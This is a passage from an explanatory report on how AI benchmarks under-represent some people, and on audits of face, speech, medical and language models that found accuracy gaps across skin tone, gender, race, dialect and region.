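Shankar and colleagues then tested whether the imbalance mattered. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched particular labels and came from a community they identified with. Two models, one trained on ImageNet and one on Open Images, were far less likely to recognise grooms in these pictures than in the standard test images. The ImageNet model often labelled Indian grooms as chain mail. The researchers also checked web pictures with known locations. The Open Images model consistently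 classified American grooms with high confidence, but its confidence varied much more for grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

The standard tests could hardly have exposed this, because their pictures came from the same collections as the training data. The true gap may even be larger than the measured gap. Both sets of new pictures came through web tools that rely partly on image classifiers, which may have filtered out the pictures that are hardest for such models to classify.

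A more varied workforce would not have been enough to prevent the imbalance. *Datasets* reports that about 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled ImageNet. But its creators had already collected the candidate pictures from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, using nouns from an English dictionary database. The workers could accept or reject these pictures but could not add their own. Some of the categories were also a problem. The people in Hyderabad, for example, struggled to find local examples of a baseball infielder or Captain America.

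### Speech and medical images

The oldest widely used speech benchmark, TIMIT, dates from the late 1980s. According to *Datasets*, most of its 630 speakers worked for the electronics company Texas Instruments. Seventy per cent were men and 91.7% were white. Only 26 were Black, including 11 women. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or with speech or hearing impairments, but left those recordings off the published disc.

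Later collections often ask speakers to describe themselves. This avoids guesswork, but speakers can leave the questions blank. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, used the English part of Common Voice. Of its 98,579 speakers, 39% had no male or female label and 36% had no age. After removing these people, along with those who had unusual accents or too few recordings, the researchers were left with 11,209 speakers, of whom 80% were men and 51% had US accents.

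Those percentages describe only about one speaker in nine, so they may not represent Common Voice as a whole. Suppose 80% of all speakers labeled male or female are men. Men would then make up 49% of the full collection if none of the remaining speakers were men, and 88% if all of them were.

The answers a form offers also affect who is counted. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, audited six English speech collections and found that people who identified as transgender or non-binary made up between 0 and 1.4% of speakers. Common Voice had none among its 94,911 speakers. Its form allowed only one answer from "male", "female", "transgender" and "non-binary", so a transgender woman had to choose between "female" and "transgender", though both were true of her. An earlier study, using a version with an "other" category, had found between 8 and 86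 such speakers, depending on the language. The zero may therefore reflect the form, and people's reluctance to identify themselves publicly, as much as who took part.

The highest share, 1.4%, is not obviously too low. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.5% to 0.6% of Americans are transgender, though that estimate leaves out some non-binary people. But the 1.4% is about 80 people, and the 0.8% in another collection is one speaker. Sheppard and colleagues consider these numbers too small to compare error rates reliably.

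Even test sets made for studying fairness leave people out. Meta's Fair-speech contains commands to a smart speaker from 593 paid speakers, who reported their own gender, age, ethnicity, first language and economic background. But it lacks children and old people, as *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out, and these are the age groups whose voices give most reason to expect different error rates. Meta also dropped non-binary speakers because it had too few recordings of them and did not want to publish skewed results. That choice was statistically defensible, but it means researchers cannot use Fair-speech to study those speakers.

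TIMIT is now mainly of historical interest, but LibriSpeech was still in wide use in 2025, according to *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025). Gender is the only background information LibriSpeech records about its speakers. Researchers who want to compare more groups have turned to newer collections. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), for example, uses Common Voice and Fair-speech as tests.

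Many collections lack the information needed to count who is in them. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites a survey of 66 open speech collections in which more than a third gave no information about speakers' gender. VoxCeleb, a large collection for recognising who is speaking, provides gender labels, but *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (2023) notes that the documentation does not explain where they came from. VoxCeleb's makers describe it as gender-balanced, although men make up 55% of the speakers in its first version and 61% in its second.

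Missing labels have more serious consequences in medicine. In 2017 researchers trained a neural network that detected melanoma, a skin cancer, about as accurately as experts. Buolamwini and Gebru objected that nobody could measure how accurate such a system was for different skin types without images labelled for characteristics such as skin colour. Chest X-rays can be easier to study because hospitals hold records about the patients. Yang and colleagues, for example, could compare a model's errors on the Boston X-rays by sex, age and race. Nearly half of those X-rays were of women.

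### Questions and answers

Counting people in a language benchmark is harder, because most test questions have no speaker or face. Researchers can instead count the people the questions are about and the people who wrote them.

For *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) chose 30 benchmarks, including MMLU. They picked 20 because researchers cited them most and 10 because they appeared most often in reports on leading language models in late 2024. Two people read the paper that introduced each benchmark and recorded the information it contained about the benchmark's creators.

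People wrote or checked questions for 29 of the 30 benchmarks, but 17 of the 29 papers introducing these benchmarks gave no information about who those people were, and none reported their gender, age or ethnicity. The four papers that mentioned a country of origin or recruitment all named the United States, Canada or North America. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers. All but one of the benchmarks were entirely in English, and fewer than half of the papers stated the benchmark's language.

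Kraft and colleagues used Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, to look up the people and places mentioned in 20 of the datasets. Benchmarks based on Wikipedia had large gender gaps. One of them, DROP, drew on history articles and summaries of American football games. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to check. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the named locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom.

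When a benchmark had no links to Wikipedia, Kraft and colleagues used software to match names to Wikidata entries. The software identified 480 real people in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and athletes were prominent among the men. But the characters in such problems are usually invented, and the software may have matched ordinary first names to famous people who share them, so the GSM8K results on occupation are doubtful.

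Searching the questions for gendered words is simpler and avoids that problem. In CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life, Kraft and colleagues found "he", "man" or "his" in 179 questions but "she", "woman", "her" or "hers" in only 49. The person's gender made no difference to the answer, so the question writers had defaulted to men.

Kraft and colleagues suspect a link between North American authors and questions about North America, but they could not test it because the papers said too little about the people involved. Their count also covers what the questions are about, not who asks them. A model that knows little about Nigerian history will probably disappoint many Nigerian users, but those users also ask about software and cooking, and a count of places does not measure how well the model answers those questions.

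Many of these benchmarks have become too easy for the strongest models, and developers have mostly replaced them with harder ones, such as MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Kraft and colleagues found similar priorities in the older papers. Of the 30 papers, 16 gave greater difficulty as a reason for the new benchmark, and none gave better representation of people. Some newer tests, such as the multilingual Global MMLU, do cover more languages. Branford and Kraft argue that developers don't rely on benchmarks any less despite growing awareness of their limitations, partly because there is nothing better to use.

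### A test for bias that is itself uneven

CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for detecting stereotypes in language models, contains 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. Each pair has one sentence about a disadvantaged group and one about an advantaged group, and the benchmark measures whether a model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotypical one. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes CrowS-Pairs among the fairness datasets researchers use most and compares its contents with 2024 US population figures.

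| Group | CrowS-Pairs (%) | US population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.1 | 13.6 |
| White | 44.3 | 58.9 |
| Hispanic | 5.3 | 19.1 |

A test for bias against a minority needs many examples about that minority, so a larger Black share than in the population can be an advantage, although Zhang and colleagues regard it as a skew that could distort results. They also report that disabled people appear in 50% of the disability items but make up 22.1% of the population. The 50% figure is probably a result of the design, since each pair names two groups. The low Hispanic share is a more serious defect, because a model's overall score on racial bias will depend very little on how it treats Hispanic people.

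Zhang and colleagues summarise each mismatch in a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

B = Σ P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) )

Here P(a) is a group's share of the benchmark, Q(a) is its share of the population, and the sum runs over all groups. B is 0 when the two shares match for every group. For CrowS-Pairs, B is 0.27 for race and 0.003 for gender.

This formula is poor at detecting missing groups because it weights each term by the group's share of the benchmark, so an absent group adds nothing to the sum. On the population figures above, a benchmark that left out Hispanic people but otherwise mirrored the population would score 0.21, better than CrowS-Pairs. A single accuracy figure can also hide a missing group.

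### What a count can prove

Counting the people in a benchmark can prove that it could not have revealed a particular failure. The published TIMIT disc had no speakers with foreign accents, so testing on it could not show that a speech recogniser failed them. A benchmark that includes only a few people from a group can also miss failures. If a face recognition system made no mistakes on one picture of each of the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, its true error rate for such women could still be nearly 13%, because a system with that error rate would get all 22 right about one time in 20.

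But counting who is in a dataset cannot prove that a model fails the people who are missing or rare. *Datasets* gives a counterexample from the Adult dataset, in which models use 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Black people and women are minorities in the data, yet a standard model is about 91% accurate for Black people and 93% for women, compared with 85% overall. Almost everyone in both groups earned less than the cut-off, so the model could predict a low income for them and usually be right. The chapter calls this result atypical, since models more often do worse for disadvantaged groups.

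Shankar and colleagues' results also varied more across categories than their image counts would suggest. The Open Images model was much less reliable on grooms from some countries, but its results for some other categories were similar across countries, even though the whole collection was short of pictures from outside North America and Europe.

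## Audits that retested systems on more varied people

Researchers can find out how well a model works for people a benchmark leaves out by testing it on them. In an audit, they run a finished system, often one a company already sells, on a new test set with enough people from each group to score each group separately. They don't need the system's code or training data, because they can send it pictures or recordings as any customer would.

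Recent audits still find gaps. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested widely used vision models on photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The models tended to do best for people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst for people aged 50 or over, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. A smaller audit in 2018 had made this kind of testing widely known.

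### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well commercial software guessed people's gender from the 1,270 portraits of politicians in their Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Politicians were suitable because they are public figures whose governments publish their portraits under permissive licences.

To include enough women, Buolamwini and Gebru started from a ranking of countries by the share of women in parliament. Rwanda came first and the Nordic countries were near the top, so they chose Rwanda, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They then added Senegal and South Africa, the next African countries in the ranking, to include more people with darker skin. Three people, including both authors, labelled every face by gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type labels. The analysis grouped skin types into only "lighter" and "darker", so a label that was off by one type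 was less likely to affect the results.

In April and May 2017, they submitted the portraits to products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems developed in Western and Asian countries tended to work better on people from their own region.

| Faces given the wrong gender (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
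|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's product was 93.7% accurate overall, but it was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors.

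Splitting the results by skin type alone would have hidden part of the problem. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people overall, but 0.7% for darker-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that, within the darker-skinned group, error rates reached 47% for women with skin types associated with being Black. The software had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have been about as accurate for these women.

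Reweighting the results to match the mix of people in the older IJB-A benchmark, in which only 4.4% are darker-skinned women, gives overall error rates of about 2% for Microsoft, 3% for Face++ and 5% for IBM. The three products stay in the same order, so a buyer would still have picked the best one for darker-skinned women, but would have expected about one mistake in 45 faces when the rate for those women was one in five.

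Buolamwini and Gebru showed how much an average score would have concealed. Their audit does not show that a benchmark had misled these companies' customers. None of the three companies had published a score on a gender classification benchmark in its documentation, and Face++'s terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

### The repeat audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names two months later. All three companies released new versions of their products. Raji and Buolamwini tested those versions on the same portraits in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon was promoting its face recognition software to police forces, and Kairos, a small firm, had responded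 publicly to the first audit.

| Gap between the best- and worst-served groups (percentage points) | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

In August 2018, all five products did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men. The three companies from the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the improvement did not come at other groups' expense. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%, close to the first three companies' rates in 2017.

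Raji and Buolamwini concluded that publicly naming companies had led them to improve their systems. This is plausible because IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The comparison group was also very small, with only those two companies.

The companies might instead have improved only on portraits like these. They did not have the benchmark, but they could rebuild it from the published paper, and IBM reported results on its own replica. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on pictures of 80 celebrities. When the products guessed gender, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was only 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. It was 19.1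 points for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered. The improvements therefore seem to have carried over to a different kind of picture.

The improvements in gender classification did not carry over to guessing people's ages. On that task, the gap between groups was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. The age results are less certain than the gender results because the researchers calculated each celebrity's age from the photo's upload date. An old photo uploaded years later would be labeled with the wrong age.

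The 2018 figures may also overstate the products' accuracy, because Raji and Buolamwini excluded pictures in which the software found no face. Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns on bias in AI, after face analysis software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. That kind of failure would not lower a product's score here.

### Objections to the face audits

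Amazon disputed the repeat audit in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, where Matt Wood, a general manager in the company's cloud division, called the audit misleading. Rekognition, Amazon's image software, can describe a face, for example by guessing the person's gender. It can also recognize a face by matching it against others, as police do when they search for a suspect. Wood said that the two functions use different technology and training data, so nobody should judge face recognition by a test of gender classification.

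About two dozen AI researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, replied in an open letter. According to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition*, they argued that face recognition and face analysis are closely related, that developers can use face recognition data to train face analysis models, and that bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. DevClass reported that the researchers also denied that Raji and Buolamwini had claimed to measure recognition accuracy.

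Wood was right that a gender test does not measure recognition, and Buolamwini and Gebru had left that question to future work. But recognition systems also turned out to work less well for some groups. In her testimony, Buolamwini cited a government-backed test of eleven commercial face recognition systems, in which the amount of light people's skin reflected had the largest effect on accuracy. The systems were less accurate and slower for people with darker skin. NIST later found large differences between groups in many more recognition systems.

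Wood also objected that the audit ignored confidence scores, which indicate how certain the software is of each answer. Amazon advised police to use only matches with at least 99% confidence, but the auditors counted every answer. Excluding less confident answers can change the results a great deal. IBM, which counted only answers above 99% confidence, reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% on the original.

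A high cut-off can hide a gap as well as reduce it. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99% cut-off would therefore have discarded more of the darker-skinned women's pictures, turning many wrong answers into no answer. To make a fair comparison, a company would have to report how many people in each group got no answer. Microsoft and Face++ did not give customers confidence scores for gender in 2017, so those customers could not have applied a cut-off. MIT Media Lab's *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined* notes that the only police force known to be using Rekognition had undercut Amazon's argument that researchers were choosing the wrong settings.

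Wood's last complaint was that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an old version. Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018 and then tested it on more than 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Amazon found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately Rekognition classified gender. Wood gave no error rates, and people in one ethnic group can have very different skin tones. Still, Rekognition's small gender gap in the later celebrity test fits his claim that the product had improved.

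Differences between the photographs might also have caused the gap in error rates, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African members, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and had the most consistent lighting. In this group, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. No product misclassified any of the roughly 27 lighter-skinned women. Because that sample was so small, their true error rate could have been as high as 10%, but that is still far below the rates for darker-skinned women.

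In the repeat audit, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to about 1.5% on the same portraits, so the portraits must have contained enough information to classify nearly all of these women correctly. This is a stronger answer to the objection about photo quality than comparing portraits from the same parliament, where quality may still differ by skin tone because default camera settings often expose lighter skin better.

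### Speech recognition

In 2026 Ginjala and colleagues found that all nine speech recognisers they tested had their highest word error rate for Black or African American speakers. Koenecke and co-authors had reported a similar problem six years earlier in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, for which they had products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribe interviews with Black and white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and it was nearly twice as high for Black speakers with every product, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company disclosures.

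Koenecke and co-authors also compared recordings of Black and white speakers saying identical phrases. The gap was just as large, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. They concluded that the main problem was the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that interprets sounds, rather than the part that predicts likely next words.

Newer work suggests that grammar also affects how accurately recognisers transcribe speech. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. They compared two common features of African American English. Speakers may shorten a group of consonants at the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", or leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Leaving out the verb raised the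 word error rate of the whole utterance more than shortening the consonants, which mostly affected the transcription of that one word.

The two studies are compatible. Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases, which removed differences in grammar, so that comparison could not have detected an effect of grammar in ordinary conversation. Mojarad and Tang had no white speakers for comparison, so they could measure how particular features affect a recogniser but not the size of the racial gap. They also found that larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Similarly, Metzger and colleagues found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink across systems released from 2021 to 2025.

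The speech companies seem to have responded less openly than the face analysis companies. *Whose Risks Count?* lists the racial gap among the problems that the five companies did not disclose before or after the audit.

### Medicine

The 2025 audit of CheXzero, the chest X-ray model described earlier, could use patient records to compare groups. An earlier audit of models that detect skin cancer needed a new collection of photographs, because few existing ones recorded patients' skin tone. Daneshjou and colleagues created the Diverse Dermatology Images collection for *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022). It has 656 photographs from 570 Stanford patients, with roughly equal numbers in three bands of skin tone and diagnoses confirmed by laboratory tests.

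Three existing models did much worse on these photographs than on their developers' own tests, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. Dermatologists who judged the same photographs were also less accurate on dark skin. Other medical benchmarks may therefore contain more errors for dark skin, because they often use dermatologists' opinions as the correct answers. When Daneshjou and colleagues trained the models further on some of the new photographs, the gap between light and dark skin closed. The photographs were a small collection from one hospital, however, so the gap might not close elsewhere.

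Medical staff also use speech recognition. *Decoding disparities*, a 2024 study by Zolnoori and colleagues, tested four recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review, reports that Amazon's general product, the most accurate of the four, had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Whisper had a median of 84% across all patients, compared with an error rate of a few per cent on LibriSpeech.

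Zolnoori and colleagues also counted a word as wrong if the recogniser heard it correctly but attributed it to the wrong speaker, which often happened when people spoke quickly or over each other. Those figures therefore do not mean that the software misheard most of the words. Amazon's product had an average error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. If Black patients in the study gave shorter answers, part of the racial gap could come from the length of their answers rather than their pronunciation, but their records would still contain more mistakes.

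### Building a test set with consent

Auditing a system on people whom benchmarks leave out requires pictures of them, and collecting those pictures can cause them harm. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr. The photographers had allowed reuse of their pictures, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to face recognition research. *Saving Face*, by Raji and colleagues, also mentions a start-up that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect face images of millions of citizens.

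Sony AI, the research arm of the Japanese electronics company, tried to show that researchers could do better with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. Xiang and colleagues hired companies to recruit adults who would submit pictures of themselves. Participants had to agree to the publication of their pictures and pass a short English test to make sure they could understand the consent form. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony AI then tries to replace their pictures with similar ones. The recruiting companies were not allowed to pay people to bring in friends, since friends might feel pressure to sign. Half of the participants were paid at least twelve times the local minimum wage.

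Participants described their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. The researchers asked for ancestry instead of race, and for pronouns because people usually share them more openly than their gender identity. They also asked about disability and pregnancy, but published those answers only as totals. They used software to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates, then checked every picture by hand.

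Xiang and colleagues bought 28,703 pictures for about $308,500 and spent around $450,000 more on checks, legal work and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each published picture, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at some point over two to three years. GeoDE, a collection of pictures without people, cost $1.08 per picture, also excluding researchers' time.

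The researchers rejected 5,855 pictures because of problems with the consent or copyright forms, and removed another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person pictured. The recruiting companies may have encouraged such fraud by offering more money for groups that were hard to find, such as older people. The suspicious pictures were more likely to show older people, as well as people with lighter skin. In a final check of 400 of the remaining people, the researchers found 14 whose pictures were already online, which suggests that about 3.5% of the collection was still doubtful.

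FHIBE draws 45% of its pictures from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania, and 4% from Europe, so it is neither balanced nor representative of the world. This mix helps researchers study people whom other collections neglect, but an average score over the whole set would not describe performance for any population a system is likely to be used on.

The results varied between models more than the general pattern suggests. One face detector, RetinaFace, did best for women with very light skin and Asian ancestry, and worst for men with light skin and African ancestry. Another, MTCNN, did best for women with light skin and African ancestry, and worst for men with medium skin and European ancestry. Here "women" and "men" mean people who use "she" and "he". A company could not have used an audit of one detector to predict where the other would do worst.

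Xiang and colleagues found that software for detecting people in pictures was more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter-skinned people on FACET, an older collection. They traced the conflict partly to how much of each person's body was visible. On FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, one widely used detector showed no significant difference between skin tones. A researcher who used only one of the collections might have reported a confident but misleading conclusion about skin tone.

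The researchers also examined two general models that link pictures and text, CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP was more likely to connect people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes. The researchers asked BLIP-2 what crime a person in a picture had committed. The correct response was that the picture could not show this, but BLIP-2 sometimes gave abusive answers, and did so more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and men.

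*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models that answer questions about pictures, using more than 100,000 pairs of a face and a question about hiring, law or healthcare for each model. Two of the models, CLIP and BLIP-2, were already old when the study came out. The study found that the main problem was unjustified guessing rather than unequal treatment. The models routinely inferred qualifications, illness or threat from a face, and the worst did so on 99% of the questions that a face cannot answer. A model that guessed equally badly about everyone could still get a good result in an audit that only compared groups.

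### Small samples, chosen groups and unknown causes

Audits often have few people in each group. In the celebrity test, each of the four groups had 20 people with 20 pictures each, so Microsoft's gender gap of 0.25 points is a single picture out of 400. Those 400 pictures are also less informative than pictures of 400 different people, because software that makes an error on one picture of a celebrity will probably make errors on others. *Gender Shades* is more reliable because it included about 270 darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate of 34.7% for them has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small compared with the gap the audit found.

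Dividing the people in FHIBE by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, half of which have nine pictures or fewer. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they compared only those with at least ten people, so the smallest groups remain untested despite the effort to include them.

Auditors also choose which groups to compare, and they can miss the people with the worst results. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a study of speech recognition in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. Errors were lowest for white speakers, higher for African American speakers, higher still for speakers of Yakama English, a Native American variety, and highest for speakers of Chicano English. An audit of only Black and white speakers would have found a gap but missed the largest one. Likewise, the face audits sorted everyone into women and men,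 so they could not have detected the face verification failures that reportedly locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts.

Most audits cannot explain why a system fails, because the auditors see only its answers. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that skin colour might not be the whole cause of the errors they found, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) pointed out that the early audits had not investigated causes. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), one follow-up analysis concluded that skin type had very little effect on how software classified gender. If so, developers would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the gap between groups, though the gap would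 be just as large.

More detailed labels can help narrow down the possible causes of an accuracy gap. Xiang and colleagues found that face verification models, which decide whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for women, and they linked this to women's more varied hairstyles. If they are right, a developer could train a model to handle changes in hairstyle instead of just collecting more pictures of women. But their evidence is a statistical association in existing photographs. To confirm the cause, researchers would have to change people's hair while keeping everything else the same.

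Outsiders can rarely check a company's explanation of why its system improved. IBM and Microsoft linked their improvements after *Gender Shades* to more diverse training data, but neither published enough detail to show whether the new data, a change in training methods or something else caused them.

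## Language models tested across languages, dialects and cultures

Text benchmarks have the same weakness as benchmarks of faces and voices. A language model's headline score mostly measures how well it handles standard English and knowledge common in North America and Europe. Nearly all the popular question-answering benchmarks that Kraft and colleagues counted are entirely in English. Such a score barely reflects how well the model works for people who write in Hausa or African American English, or who ask about Ghanaian law. Branford and Kraft call a benchmark misleading if its makers market it as a test of facts about the world but most of its questions concern the West.

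A common remedy is to translate an English benchmark, but translation doesn't change what the questions are about. A question about US law is still about US law in Swahili, so a model could do well on the Swahili version of the benchmark while knowing very little about Kenya.

### Global MMLU

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) checked how many of them depend on knowing a particular place or culture. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in total, and recruited 200 professional and community annotators. At least three annotators read each question and labeled whether answering it correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. If at least half chose one of these labels, the researchers marked the question as culturally sensitive.

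Annotators marked 792 questions, or 28%, as requiring knowledge of a particular region, culture or dialect. Most of these required knowledge of a region, and very few required knowledge of a dialect. Of the questions tied to a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, compared with 4% for South Asian and 1.1% for African cultures. The United States accounted for about three quarters of the Western questions. Annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They marked every sampled question in the subject "moral scenarios", whose instructions refer to "moral standards in the US".

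Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models in 42 languages. For each language, they ranked the models on all 2,850 questions and checked how the ranking changed when they used only the marked questions or only the unmarked ones.

| Average per language | Unmarked part (2,058 questions) | Marked part (792 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Models that changed rank | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Total places moved | 3.7 | 7.3 |

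On the marked questions, for example, the small model Qwen2.5 7B fell three places in French, German and Spanish. Models from the Aya Expanse and Command R families tended to rise. Both families come from Cohere, whose research arm led the study.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of culture. The unmarked questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them would stay close to the full ranking even if the annotators had marked questions at random. Rankings based on the smaller marked part are also more affected by chance. Singh and colleagues report similar shifts in ranking on a smaller collection with 200 questions of each kind per language, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

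The two parts also cover different subjects. Humanities questions make up 56% of the marked part and 10% of the unmarked part, while science and technology questions make up 3% and 45%. A model that is good at maths and bad at history would rank lower on the marked part, whichever region the history came from. The count of regions is therefore a stronger result than the changes in rank, which show that the order of models depends on the mix of questions but not how much of that is due to culture.

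### Questions from local exams

Other researchers have avoided translation by collecting questions that people already answer in their own countries. *INCLUDE* (2024) took its questions from local exams in 44 languages. Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Native speakers and regional associations helped find school, university and professional exams, as well as tests for driving and marine licences.

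Romanou and colleagues sorted the questions by how the answers depend on place. The answer to a physics question is the same everywhere, while a speed limit varies by country. Some local facts, such as major historical events, are well documented in English, but others, such as folk practices, appear mainly in local sources. The table gives accuracy in the original languages for four commercial models and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), Gemma 4-31B. Each language counts equally in the averages, however many people speak it.

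| Accuracy (%) | Same answer everywhere | Answer varies by country | Well-documented local facts | Facts mainly in local sources | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |

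The commercial models were on average 14.5 points less accurate on facts found mainly in local sources than on well-documented ones. Some drop was expected, because the facts in the first group were ones that seemed rare outside local sources. GPT-5.5 sorted the facts imperfectly, agreeing with human annotators on 76% of a sample. Still, the size of the drop indicates how far a test of well-known facts about a country can overstate what a model knows about it.

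Among these models, the overall leader may still be the best choice for nearly every language. Gemini 3.5 Flash led in every column and came first in 55 of the 91 languages, and the order of the models stayed broadly the same from one language to the next. Another model scored higher in the remaining 36 languages, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

That buyer still would not know how often the model is wrong in a particular country. On 13.6% of the questions about local facts, the tested models as a group did no better than guessing, in both the original language and English. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these failures. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so errors in the exams may explain some of them. Exams also differ in difficulty, as *INCLUDE* acknowledges, so a lower score for one country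 does not prove a model knows less about it. Comparing models on the same exam avoids that problem.

### Language, knowledge or a bad translation

A model can fail a question in Yoruba because it reads Yoruba badly, because it lacks the fact or because the question is faulty. To separate the first two causes, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 translate every question into English. On questions about local facts, the four commercial models were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate in the original language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. Reading the local language no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the strongest models, although poor translations could also have lowered the English scores.

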